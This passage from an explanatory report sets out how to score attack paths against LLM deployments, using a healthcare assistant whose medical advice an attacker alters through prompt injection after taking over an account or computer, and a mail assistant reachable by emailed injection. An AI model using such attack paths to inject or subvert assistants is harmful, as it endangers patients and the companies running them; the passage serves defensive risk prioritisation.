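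The six steps assess one flaw at a time, but an attack may need several. The attack trees described earlier, from *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, score the whole path more exactly, using the example of a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. A higher exploitability value means an easier step. If the attacker can choose between steps, the method uses the highest value, because the attacker will choose the easiest step. If the attacker needs every step, the method uses the lowest value, because the hardest step limits the attack.

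In one example, the attacker wants to change medical advice through prompt injection. The attacker first needs control over what the model receives, and the study considers five ways to get it:

| Way in | Exploitability | With one added control |
|---|---|---|
| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 | 2.22, with stronger protection on the computer |
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 | 1.23, with a stronger login |
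| Misuse an authorised account | 2.84 | 1.23, with tighter permissions |
| Intercept web traffic | 2.22 | Not changed in this example |
| Steal a session or access key | 2.07 | Not changed in this example |

The easiest way in and the injection that follows both have a value of 3.89, so the whole path gets 3.89. The method then adds 3.60 for the harm from false medical advice and rounds the total up to a score of 7.5.

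A stronger login alone leaves the score at 7.5, because the attacker can still take over a computer. By the study's formulas, protecting only the computers would lower the score to 6.5, and using all three controls would lower it to 5.9. The study rates the cost of each control from 1 to 4. The stronger login costs 3 and the computer protection costs 2, so in this example the cheaper control is the better first purchase, which a list of separate flaws would not show.

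The method takes much more work than the six steps. The researchers built three trees for one assistant, covering false medical advice, leaked records and loss of access. They had to choose a CVE for each step and decide how each control would change its value.

The extra detail doesn't prevent mistakes about the attack path. In the healthcare example, the attacker must take over or misuse an account, computer or connection before injecting anything. A stranger can attack the mail assistant without this first step, by sending an email. If the company added that route with an exploitability of 3.89, the score would return to 7.5 even with all three controls in place.

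Taking the lowest value along a path also means that a path with five difficult steps can score the same as a path with one. Path scoring is probably worth the effort for a few systems that could cause serious harm, particularly when the company is deciding which controls to buy. It is too slow to use for every new disclosure.

### Can a small team keep these records?

A small company may have nobody whose main job is security, and even a good procedure fails if nobody updates the records. The experts who worked with Shi and colleagues needed about 30 minutes per case just to decide whether a flaw in a component affected a project, so 100 alerts would take about 50 hours at that rate.

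AI agents can do some of this work cheaply. The same study tested nine models, and the two best did well in different ways. If the results held for 100 similar alerts, about 29 of them real, a team could expect roughly this:

| Model | Cost | Alerts marked as real | Real flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $60 | 34 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $108 | 24 | 8 |

GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate overall, but Opus 4.6 missed fewer real flaws, which matters more here. These estimates are rough because the study included only 22 real flaws. Newer models may do better. The agents judged only whether a flaw affected a project's code, not who could send email to an assistant or which files it could open.

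An agent that checks alerts is another deployment to protect. It reads the company's code and looks up information on the web, so it needs limits on what it can send out.

A simpler approach is to restrict the most capable agents first. The company would find every agent that can run commands, delete data, send messages or read many people's files, and remove any powers that agent doesn't need. This takes far fewer records and reduces the harm from flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

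In the example of three flaws, however, restricting the coding agent would deal with only one of the four urgent results. The company would still have a public server open to takeover and a mail assistant leaking documents. The help bot would rank last in any search for capable agents because it has no tools.

A small team could combine the two approaches by turning on automatic updates for ordinary software, restricting its most capable agents, and keeping a short record for every system that outsiders can reach or that handles private data. Each record would need to list the product and model, who can supply text, what the system can do and with whose permissions, how data can leave, and whom to call. The records for the three deployments would fit on a page and would be enough to reach most of the results in the first table of flaws. The exception is the web program, for which the team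 would also need to know what the help bot's server contains and what else it can connect to.
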